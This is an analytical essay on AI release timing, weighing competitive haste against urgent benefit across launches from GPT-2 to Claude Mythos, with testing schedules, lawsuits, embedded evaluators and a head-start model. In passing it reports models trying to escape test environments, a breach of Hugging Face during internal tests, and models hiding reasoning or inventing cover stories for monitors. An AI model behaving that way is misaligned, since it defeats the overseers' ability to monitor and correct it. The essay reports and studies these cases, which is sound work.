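Opus 5.5 came out four days later and was very probably the model in question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as the company's first release since the call to slow down. It came out only 19 days after Astra, and outside evaluators had tested it in advance, so Anthropic must have been working on it before Astra launched. Astra could have moved the release date by days or weeks, but it can't be the reason Anthropic built the model. The previous model in the series, Opus 5, came out on July 24, and a gap of 60 days is only a little shorter than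 usual for the leading developers.

The planned share sale is another possible motive. Anthropic's shares didn't begin trading until November, so in hindsight it could have delayed the release by several weeks. But in September the plans were still changing. Reuters had earlier reported that marketing of the shares might begin in mid-October, but said that month that Anthropic might wait until after the November elections. Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on September 28, also well before the listing.

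Critics could also call the launch hypocritical, since Amodei had written ten days earlier that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Anthropic would presumably answer that Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work, so it mainly made existing abilities cheaper. This is only partly convincing. Riley (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on one test of coding agents, against 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, described it as better and cheaper than the flagship models Anthropic had released three weeks before. Still, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, not Anthropic alone.

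Riley presents OpenAI's September 22 launch, minutes after Anthropic's, as a response, and it looks like the clearest one of the month. The shared date is the stronger evidence for this, particularly as Reuters had given OpenAI four days' warning that a launch might be near. The gap of minutes adds little, because companies in the same city often launch at similar times of day. But Sol and Luna must have been finished, or nearly finished, before Anthropic launched. OpenAI may have rushed them out that day or kept them ready until a rival launched, and only rushing them would be competitive haste.

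Competition probably played some part in when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The main evidence is that three people familiar with the discussions said so, and the release dates add little to their account. A launch plan from September 2, the day before Astra came out, would show whether Anthropic had originally meant to release the model later.

Even if it had, the earlier date may have been better for users. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to get around the limits of its test environment 85% less often than Opus 5. Customers who switched from Opus 5 in September would have had a safer and cheaper model sooner.

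## What staff, court records and embedded evaluators show

People inside a company can give the most direct evidence of motive, because they may have seen its launch plan before a rival moved and heard why the date changed. But most see only part of a decision. A safety tester knows how many days she had for her tests. Unless she attended the meeting that set the launch date, she knows the reason for it only secondhand.

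### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference in May 2024, and insiders later told two newspapers that the launch was rushed. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to finish a new set of tests by the launch date the company's leaders had chosen. One person said OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. In September The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had only nine days for testing and that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google.

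The critics were anonymous, and readers can't tell whether any of them heard the executives name Google as the reason. The best witness in either article is a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. This person had reason to defend the tests and thought they were sufficient, but confirmed that they took one week and that the timing was tight.

OpenAI almost certainly hurried, but the evidence on why is weaker. A company that believed people needed GPT-4o at once would also have shortened its tests, so the short schedule doesn't favor competitive haste over urgent benefit. The reported wish to beat Google is evidence of competitive haste, if the Journal's sources were right about it.

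The Journal reported that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed, which bears on whether the timing was justified. That August, OpenAI published a rating of "medium," a level at which its rules permitted release. More than 100 outside testers had worked on versions of the model since March. But according to the *GPT-4o system card*, METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test AI systems for dangerous behavior, did their work after OpenAI had released the text version.

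### Days for o3, months for GPT-4

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time much further, from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) summarizes the report, which drew on eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons before answering. One person who was testing o3 at the time called the change "reckless."

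These people knew their own testing schedules, and those who had tested GPT-4 could compare them with the schedule for that model. They also had something to lose by complaining. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." METR made a similar complaint under its own name, though testers do have a professional interest in longer tests. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time for o3 than for an earlier model, o1, and thought its results might be less complete. The sources attributed the cut in testing time to competition, including from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, but they were less well placed to explain it because few testers take part in choosing a launch date.

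OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are." OpenAI also said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates, so some may have started well before the last week.

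A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, but automation speeds up only the work a machine can do. Suppose OpenAI tested GPT-4 continuously for six months, or 26 weeks, and could have automated 90% of the work and run that part 100 times as fast. The automated part would take about a quarter of a week and the rest 2.6 weeks, for a total of just over 2.8 weeks. To finish in one week with the same number of people, OpenAI would have to automate about 97% of the work. An automated test could also miss abilities like those that testers found only after two months, if nobody had known to look for them.

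The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI in some ways. GPT-4's six months included fixing problems as well as finding them. A company can also shorten testing by adding testers, or by reusing earlier results if a new model differs little from the last one. The important question is which dangers the short test left out, and the newspaper's sources answered it only in general terms.

### Testing time in 2026

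In July 2026, a week after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, some outside testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, so their actual testing time could be even shorter. Axios didn't name the models, so these accounts can't show how long outsiders had with Astra or any other release.

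By then, the amount of testing in the last weeks before release had also become a poorer measure of caution. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal tests, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the finished model could have caught it. Some outside testing is also no longer tied to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A company could therefore cut its final tests to a few days and still have had outsiders examine the model for longer than before. An outsider comparing 2023 with 2026 should count all the testing, not just the last round.

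### Staff who doubt that models can be released

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

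Researchers who run these tests can know how the models behaved, but their fear about what the executives will do is a prediction, and an informed outsider may be able to predict that just as well. Many of the sources may also have heard about the same tests from the same colleagues. Employees with shares lose money if a release is canceled, which makes their warnings more credible, although talk of models too powerful to release can also impress investors.

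Both companies replied that they were willing to move more slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold models back "even when it costs us." Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. The employees' fears are therefore poor evidence of what the company went on to do, though the pause doesn't prove them wrong, since it may have happened partly because they objected.

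Accounts from named former employees are easier to weigh. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had been ready to give up shares worth about $1.7 million rather than sign a promise not to criticize the company. He told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board that the two companies shared. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the article appeared. A company's denial of an insider's account isn't conclusive either. However, this incident concerned a skipped review, and nobody showed that competition with a rival caused it.

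### Allegations, exhibits and sworn testimony

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over plans and emails that journalists rarely see. But a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains only one side's allegations.

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, makes the most detailed allegation of competitive haste. Matthew and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. They allege that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in 2024, that Altman moved the launch to May 13 when he learned of Google's plans for May 14, and that he overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

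If the Raines proved that OpenAI dropped a later launch date because of Google, that would be competitive haste by definition. But they had no inside knowledge of the launch, and their complaint draws partly on 2024 newspaper reports, so it shouldn't count as a third independent source alongside the Post and the Journal.

Proving that a release was rushed also would not show that more time would have prevented the harm. The week of testing that the Post described was for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. More weeks of the same tests might have revealed nothing about how the model responded to a distressed teenager over several months.

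Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission produced sworn testimony and exhibits, including an email that Sam Altman sent Musk in May 2015, before they founded the company. Altman doubted that anyone could stop the development of AI, and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He wrote this privately, with no launch to defend, so it is good evidence that he already linked public benefit to beating a rival, but it doesn't show why a launch years later happened when it did.

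The testimony bears more directly on a launch decision. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department didn't think a new model needed to go before the safety board. She checked with the company's top lawyer, whose account differed. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched at its own developer conference in November 2023. Murati took part in the conversation and testified under oath, but she now runs a competing AI company, as does Musk. Her testimony suggests that Altman wanted to avoid a review, but the approaching conference could explain that just as well as pressure from a rival could.

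Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified about a long memo he wrote for the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Murati. Asked about this, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." Even a co-founder who sat on the board had relied on a colleague's account, so an anonymous tester's explanation of a launch date deserves at least as much caution. The trial settled none of this, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

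### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators could check such accounts without a lawsuit. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving METR employee-like access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. The terms below come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

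| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past runs |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them, but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

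METR is also studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error. The fourth organization, Goodfire, will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lets the company ask evaluators to delay publication. Mowshowitz thinks these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

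None of these agreements covers why a company chose its launch date. Anthropic wants evaluators to report on the risks of building its models, and OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Outsiders can therefore learn more from this work about whether a launch date was justified than about why the company chose it. The work mainly covers harms, since nobody has asked evaluators to measure what users gain from an earlier release.

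Embedded evaluators may come across evidence of motive. In September Amodei wrote that they should verify that companies keep their safety commitments, which could include comparing a promised delay with the original schedule. But at OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge. It also excludes much of the evidence on motive, because people often give the real reason for a release date only in conversation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

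METR's first results from inside Anthropic show how much a company can withhold. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

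Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked for the full version, and Anthropic declined. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied on December 4 that Anthropic's reasoning for declining reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

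The redactions are weak evidence for Byrne's concern, because a company trying to win a race and a company that wanted the whole industry to slow down would both hide methods that could help rivals. Anthropic's answer to the second request will be more informative. Sharing the report with a committee that keeps it confidential wouldn't speed up anyone's research, so Anthropic has little ground for refusing on the stated reason unless it doubts that the committee can keep the secret.

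Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

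Evaluators can only check claims that are specific enough to be proved false. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for this (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). "People need this now" is also too vague. A claim about dates would be much easier to check. Each month a company could give its evaluator the current launch plan, and after a launch the evaluator could publish how many days the planned date had moved since a rival's announcement. Rivals would learn little from that number, and outsiders would no longer have to guess what the original plan was.

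### No duty to explain the date

No law requires a company to publish that number, and none of the main AI laws requires it to explain why it released a model when it did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a company releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that gives the release date and the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a false claim that users urgently needed the model wouldn't normally count as one.

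SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. Launching early because of a rival is neither of these in itself, so an employee who reported it would be protected only if the rush had also created such a danger or led the company to break its published rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but not to explain their launch dates.

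Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. For the most capable models, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report in which they justify why the risks are acceptable, describe how they decided to proceed, and state whether outsiders had a say in the decision. The code also treats 20 working days as enough time for most safety tests, which is a useful standard for judging the "days" that testers of OpenAI's o3 said they had.

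A company could meet these requirements without mentioning its rivals. It has to explain why the risk was acceptable, but the risk might have been just as acceptable a month later. It can describe how it decided by listing the committees that approved the release. The public would see at most a summary. But the AI Office can ask for more information, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. It could ask what launch date a company had planned before its rival's announcement, which the code doesn't require the company to volunteer.

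## Staged releases from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Outsiders can often find out who got a model first, even when the company won't explain its launch date. If a company says that some group urgently needs its model, it can give that group access first. Companies have released models in stages since at least 2019, so outsiders can check how well the order of access matched the needs the companies described.

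### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The company had trained four versions but released only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the other three over the next nine months.

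| Released in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. The second-largest version scored 0.65 points higher than the version below it, but the largest scored only 0.19 points higher than the second-largest. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the largest version.

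Cornell was one of four outside groups that studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. The others studied bias, ways to detect machine-written text, and how terrorists might use the model. Under OpenAI's standard terms, partners had to report every four weeks and submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds. The terrorism researchers, at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on writings from four extremist ideologies and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for them.

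OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector is wrong 5% of the time about either kind. It flags 95 machine-written articles and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five out of six flagged articles were written by people.

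The company watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, mostly just after the announcement, but no working tools or campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues admit that they could hardly have seen what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The finding is also little evidence about the largest version, which the public didn't have yet.

The larger versions of GPT-2 went first to people studying their dangers, which fits OpenAI's stated fear of misuse. OpenAI never said that anyone urgently needed GPT-2. Programmers and writers were already building autocomplete tools with the smaller versions, so the delay probably did them little harm.

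Some researchers, including François Chollet, who created a popular AI programming library, called GPT-2's staged release a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* reports that many researchers thought the secrecy made OpenAI's results harder to check, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt. Opinion was still split in August, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI did get attention, but it then spent months negotiating with partners and testing detectors, which a company that only wanted headlines would have had little reason to do.

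By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November one group had published a similar model. Others released larger models that fall, but OpenAI kept to its plan, saying it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Keeping to the plan is only weak evidence against competitive haste, because OpenAI had no GPT-2 sales to lose by waiting.

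### A paid interface and a waiting list

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, its next model. From June 2020 it let selected applicants use the model through a paid interface. The company said this would fund its research, that few people had the computers to run such a large model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. That September Microsoft, its biggest investor, got an exclusive license to the model itself. Other developers had to join a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI didn't claim that anyone needed GPT-3 urgently, and it didn't select customers by need.

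OpenAI also used a waiting list when it announced DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, in April 2022. The start-up Stability AI planned to release a similar model, Stable Diffusion, first on its own machines and then as weights that anyone could download. The weights leaked 12 days after the first step (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Stability AI officially released them on August 22.

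OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on September 28, five weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion, a free rival. OpenAI credited better safeguards, but Stable Diffusion had also made the list much less useful for preventing misuse and keeping customers. Still, OpenAI had begun inviting a million people from the list in July, before Stable Diffusion came out, so it would probably have opened DALL-E 2 to everyone fairly soon anyway.

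### Blind users and GPT-4's vision

Be My Eyes, the first partner to get access to GPT-4's ability to interpret images, runs an app that connects blind people by video with sighted volunteers. It used GPT-4 to build an assistant, now called Be My AI, that describes photos from a user's phone. A blind person could use it to check a label or a screen without calling a volunteer.

A small group of employees started testing the assistant in early February 2023, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried it from March to early August. By September the test had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day.

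The testers found errors that a sighted person would have caught at a glance. The assistant sometimes confidently described things that weren't there, in one case a dish that wasn't on the menu. Be My Eyes reduced errors during the test but still warned people not to rely on the assistant for reading prescriptions, checking food for allergens or crossing the street. Users also wanted to know what people around them looked like, as sighted people do. OpenAI restricted descriptions of faces to protect other people's privacy, so blind users lost part of the benefit.

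Access went first to people with an obvious need, but only to a small share of them. Be My Eyes had about 500,000 blind and low-vision users, so the 16,000 testers were about 3%. The Decoder's *How GPT-4 is helping the blind to see* reported in the spring that others could join a waiting list and that the wider rollout would depend on the testers' feedback. When OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023) came out on September 25, the company was already making image features broadly available. Be My Eyes opened its assistant to all iPhone users at about the same time and to Android users later. Most blind people therefore got the assistant no sooner than OpenAI's other customers got image features.

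The wait may have been justified. People who can't check what an assistant tells them had more to gain from early access, but they also had more to gain from the testing, because an assistant that invents things is more dangerous to them. Even if they were the right people to release it to, an earlier release might still have been too soon.

### Patients who had lost their speech

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. About ten partners had access. OpenAI had considered offering it to as many as 100 developers but scaled back after talking to policymakers, educators and others. That January, voters in New Hampshire had already received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, made with another company's tool.

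One partner was Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island. Its doctors used Voice Engine to help a young woman who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumor. They took the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. She could then type into a phone app and have it speak in her old voice. The Associated Press reported that she was doing this about 40 times a day.

Another partner, Livox, makes an app for people who can't speak. Its chief executive praised the voices but told TechCrunch a year later that Livox hadn't been able to build Voice Engine into the app, because the model needs an internet connection and many of its customers don't have one. OpenAI's partners also included HeyGen, which translates videos for businesses, so OpenAI didn't choose partners by need alone.

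By March 2025 OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine to the public. The Rhode Island patient had already been using its copy of her voice for about a year, so she didn't need a public release. One might have helped patients whose doctors weren't partners, but some of them had an alternative, because the start-up ElevenLabs had sold voice copying to the public since 2023. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress with a brain disease that had weakened her speech, used an ElevenLabs copy of her voice to address the House of Representatives.

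### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos in more stages than any of these earlier models.

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff | An early version of Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations | Mythos Preview, for defensive security work |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations, once they met security requirements | Mythos Preview |
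| June 9 | Any customer | Claude Fable 5, with hacking and most biology blocked |
| June 9 | Existing partners | Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity blocks |
| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify | One of three levels of access to newer models |

Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that it spent 24 hours reviewing Claude Mythos's behavior before letting staff use it widely. This was the company's first such review, according to its *System Card* (2026). In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic then decided against a general release, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this decision. Since a company indifferent to the risks could have released the model without breaking that policy, the decision is better evidence of Anthropic's motives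 than compliance with a rule would have been.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made a clear urgent-benefit claim. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models soon, and said defenders needed to "act now" to fix their software first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on billions of devices. Mythos had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

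Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in free use and withheld the paid version from everyone else. This is good evidence that Anthropic believed its claim about defenders, although by then its own staff had been using the model for six weeks and some partners had been using it for several weeks.

Anthropic published the first results in its May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated as serious in this code and found that about 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious.

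Defenders could not repair flaws nearly as fast as Mythos found them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 75 of them. Many of the maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Getting the model sooner would have helped them little without more people to write patches.

### From "not yet" to general release in a week

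Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that Anthropic had at first considered the model too dangerous to release.

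Anthropic is very unlikely to have built the safeguards in seven days, and it says it had been improving them for months. The two statements are easier to reconcile if they describe different standards. On June 2 Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct defenders. The ones it released on June 9 were strong but imprecise. When a customer asks about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had accepted overly broad blocking to release the model "as soon as we could."

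A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, turned up no general way around the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of testing. However, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in what Anthropic called a brief initial test. (Three days after the launch the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which returned on July 1.)

Anthropic was clearly in a hurry, but it is harder to tell why. It predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it may have wanted to sell its model before they could sell theirs. It may also have thought, as it said, that as many people as possible should get the benefits quickly.

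But defenders' urgent need can't explain the June release. Fable 5 blocked the cyber capabilities that defenders needed (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It also blocked most of the biology that Anthropic cited as a way to speed up new medicines. Security teams outside Glasswing and most biologists had the strongest claims to urgent access, but they got the older model's answers to their most important questions. Everyone else got a better assistant for programming and office work. That ordinary benefit could still justify the release, particularly if the safeguards kept the added harm small, but it is not the one Anthropic had called urgent in April.

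### Was the restraint marketing?

A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell also implies that the model is very good. Anthropic announced Mythos with benchmark scores and a long list of famous partners, so it got much of the publicity of a launch without having to serve millions of customers. It may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve them. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity, and it may have had even less in April, when it announced Mythos. Some of the staff behind GPT-2's staged release, including Jack Clark, went on to Anthropic, which he co-founded, so they already knew of the suspicion that companies withhold models for publicity.

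Skeptics could point to the small number of patches. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all kinds to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. A commenter on his post quoted a blogger who wondered why Anthropic didn't attach patches to its reports and thought it looked like "pressure to pay for protection."

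Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, yet projects had patched only 14% of the ones it had reported. The average probably covers only flaws that already have patches, which would make the two figures consistent. If a project fixes one flaw in ten days and leaves nine open, its average so far is ten days. Many reports were also recent, so projects had had little time to act on them. Outsiders can infer little from Anthropic's secrecy about unpatched flaws, because publishing the details would help attackers, and an honest company would withhold them too.

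Outsiders also confirmed that the model's abilities were real, so Anthropic was not inventing a danger to advertise an ordinary model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

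These results don't settle why Anthropic held Mythos back, because a real danger can also be good advertising. Anthropic's later decisions are more useful evidence. If it had held the model back only for publicity or for lack of chips, it could have dropped the restrictions once it was ready to sell. Instead, it kept the hacking abilities from general users in June, and in October it still required security professionals to apply for them. These restrictions annoyed paying customers and brought little new publicity, so Anthropic probably thought the abilities were dangerous. It is still unclear how much of the nine-week wait for everything else was due to caution and how much to a shortage of computing power.

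### How long should defenders go first?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026) is an attempt to calculate how long a head start like Glasswing should last. In the paper's scenario, an AI company gives defenders a new model immediately, and attackers get it W weeks later. If W is zero, everyone gets it on the first day.

Both sides then race over the same flaw. An attacker has to find it and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it, and after that only about 11% of users install it each week. Each side tries one step a week. A step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average, so the average times follow from *The Oracle's Gambit*'s estimates of p:

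| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

With Mythos, for example, the attacker finds the flaw with probability 0.31 a week and builds the exploit with probability 0.26, and 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 is about 7.1. Giving Mythos to both sides makes both faster but doubles the attacker's average lead, from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender has it, the patch comes first on average. (The full model also lets attackers study a shipped patch to find the flaw it fixes, which these averages leave out.)

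A longer head start protects defenders better, but the company loses money while it waits. It therefore chooses W to maximize

defenders' welfare − c × W,

where defenders' welfare falls with the damage from attacks and the cost of their own work, and c is what each week of waiting costs the company. For Mythos, with two flaws to fight over, the best head start is 24 weeks, or 168 days. Attacks are then about a fifth less frequent than if everyone gets the model at once. Keeping the model from both sides is worse than a head start, because defenders don't get any faster.

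Some head start was best for Mythos in 95% of the simulations, which varied the estimated probabilities. The best length is much less certain. With one flaw instead of two, the median was only 12 weeks. The result also depends on c, which nobody outside a company can measure, so the paper uses a value from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. The probabilities came from GPT-5.1, which was asked to play five security experts and estimate them from test results.

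Two omissions matter more for judging real releases. The company considers only its own losses from waiting, so the model leaves out what ordinary users lose when they get a useful product later. The model also leaves out rival companies. If a competitor released an equally capable AI system without safeguards after ten weeks, attackers would use that one, and the last 14 weeks of the head start wouldn't protect anyone.

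Glasswing's partners had nine weeks between the announcement and the general release, far less than 24. But the June 9 release gave attackers Mythos's hacking abilities only if they could get around the safeguards, so the defenders' head start continued. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that attackers have either the whole model or none of it, and leaves partial access for later work. Blocking only the dangerous abilities could protect defenders for much longer without making everyone else wait.

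### What targeted access can justify

Because a company can give a model to the people who need it most, their need doesn't by itself justify giving it to everyone. Suppose the alternative to general release is six more weeks of targeted access, and let

- N be the urgent benefit that the people in need would get from the model in those weeks,
- f be the share of N that targeted access could deliver,
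- O be the benefit to everyone else of having the model six weeks sooner, and
- H be the extra harm from opening it to everyone.

General release now is better only if

(1 − f) × N + O > H.

All the benefits are counterfactual, so they exclude anything people could get from a rival's product. If N is 100, O is 10 and H is 40, general release looks clearly right if we ignore targeted access, since 110 is more than 40. But if targeted access could deliver 80% of the urgent benefit, general release would add only 20 + 10 = 30, which is less than 40, so the company should wait. In this example, the company should release the model to everyone only if targeted access would miss more than 30% of the urgent benefit.

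The relevant share of the benefit is the share that targeted access could deliver, even if the company offered less. Be My AI reached about 3% of the app's blind users in its first six months, but OpenAI could have invited far more of them without opening the feature to its other customers. So a company that restricts targeted access to a few people can't fairly argue that only a general release would reach the rest.

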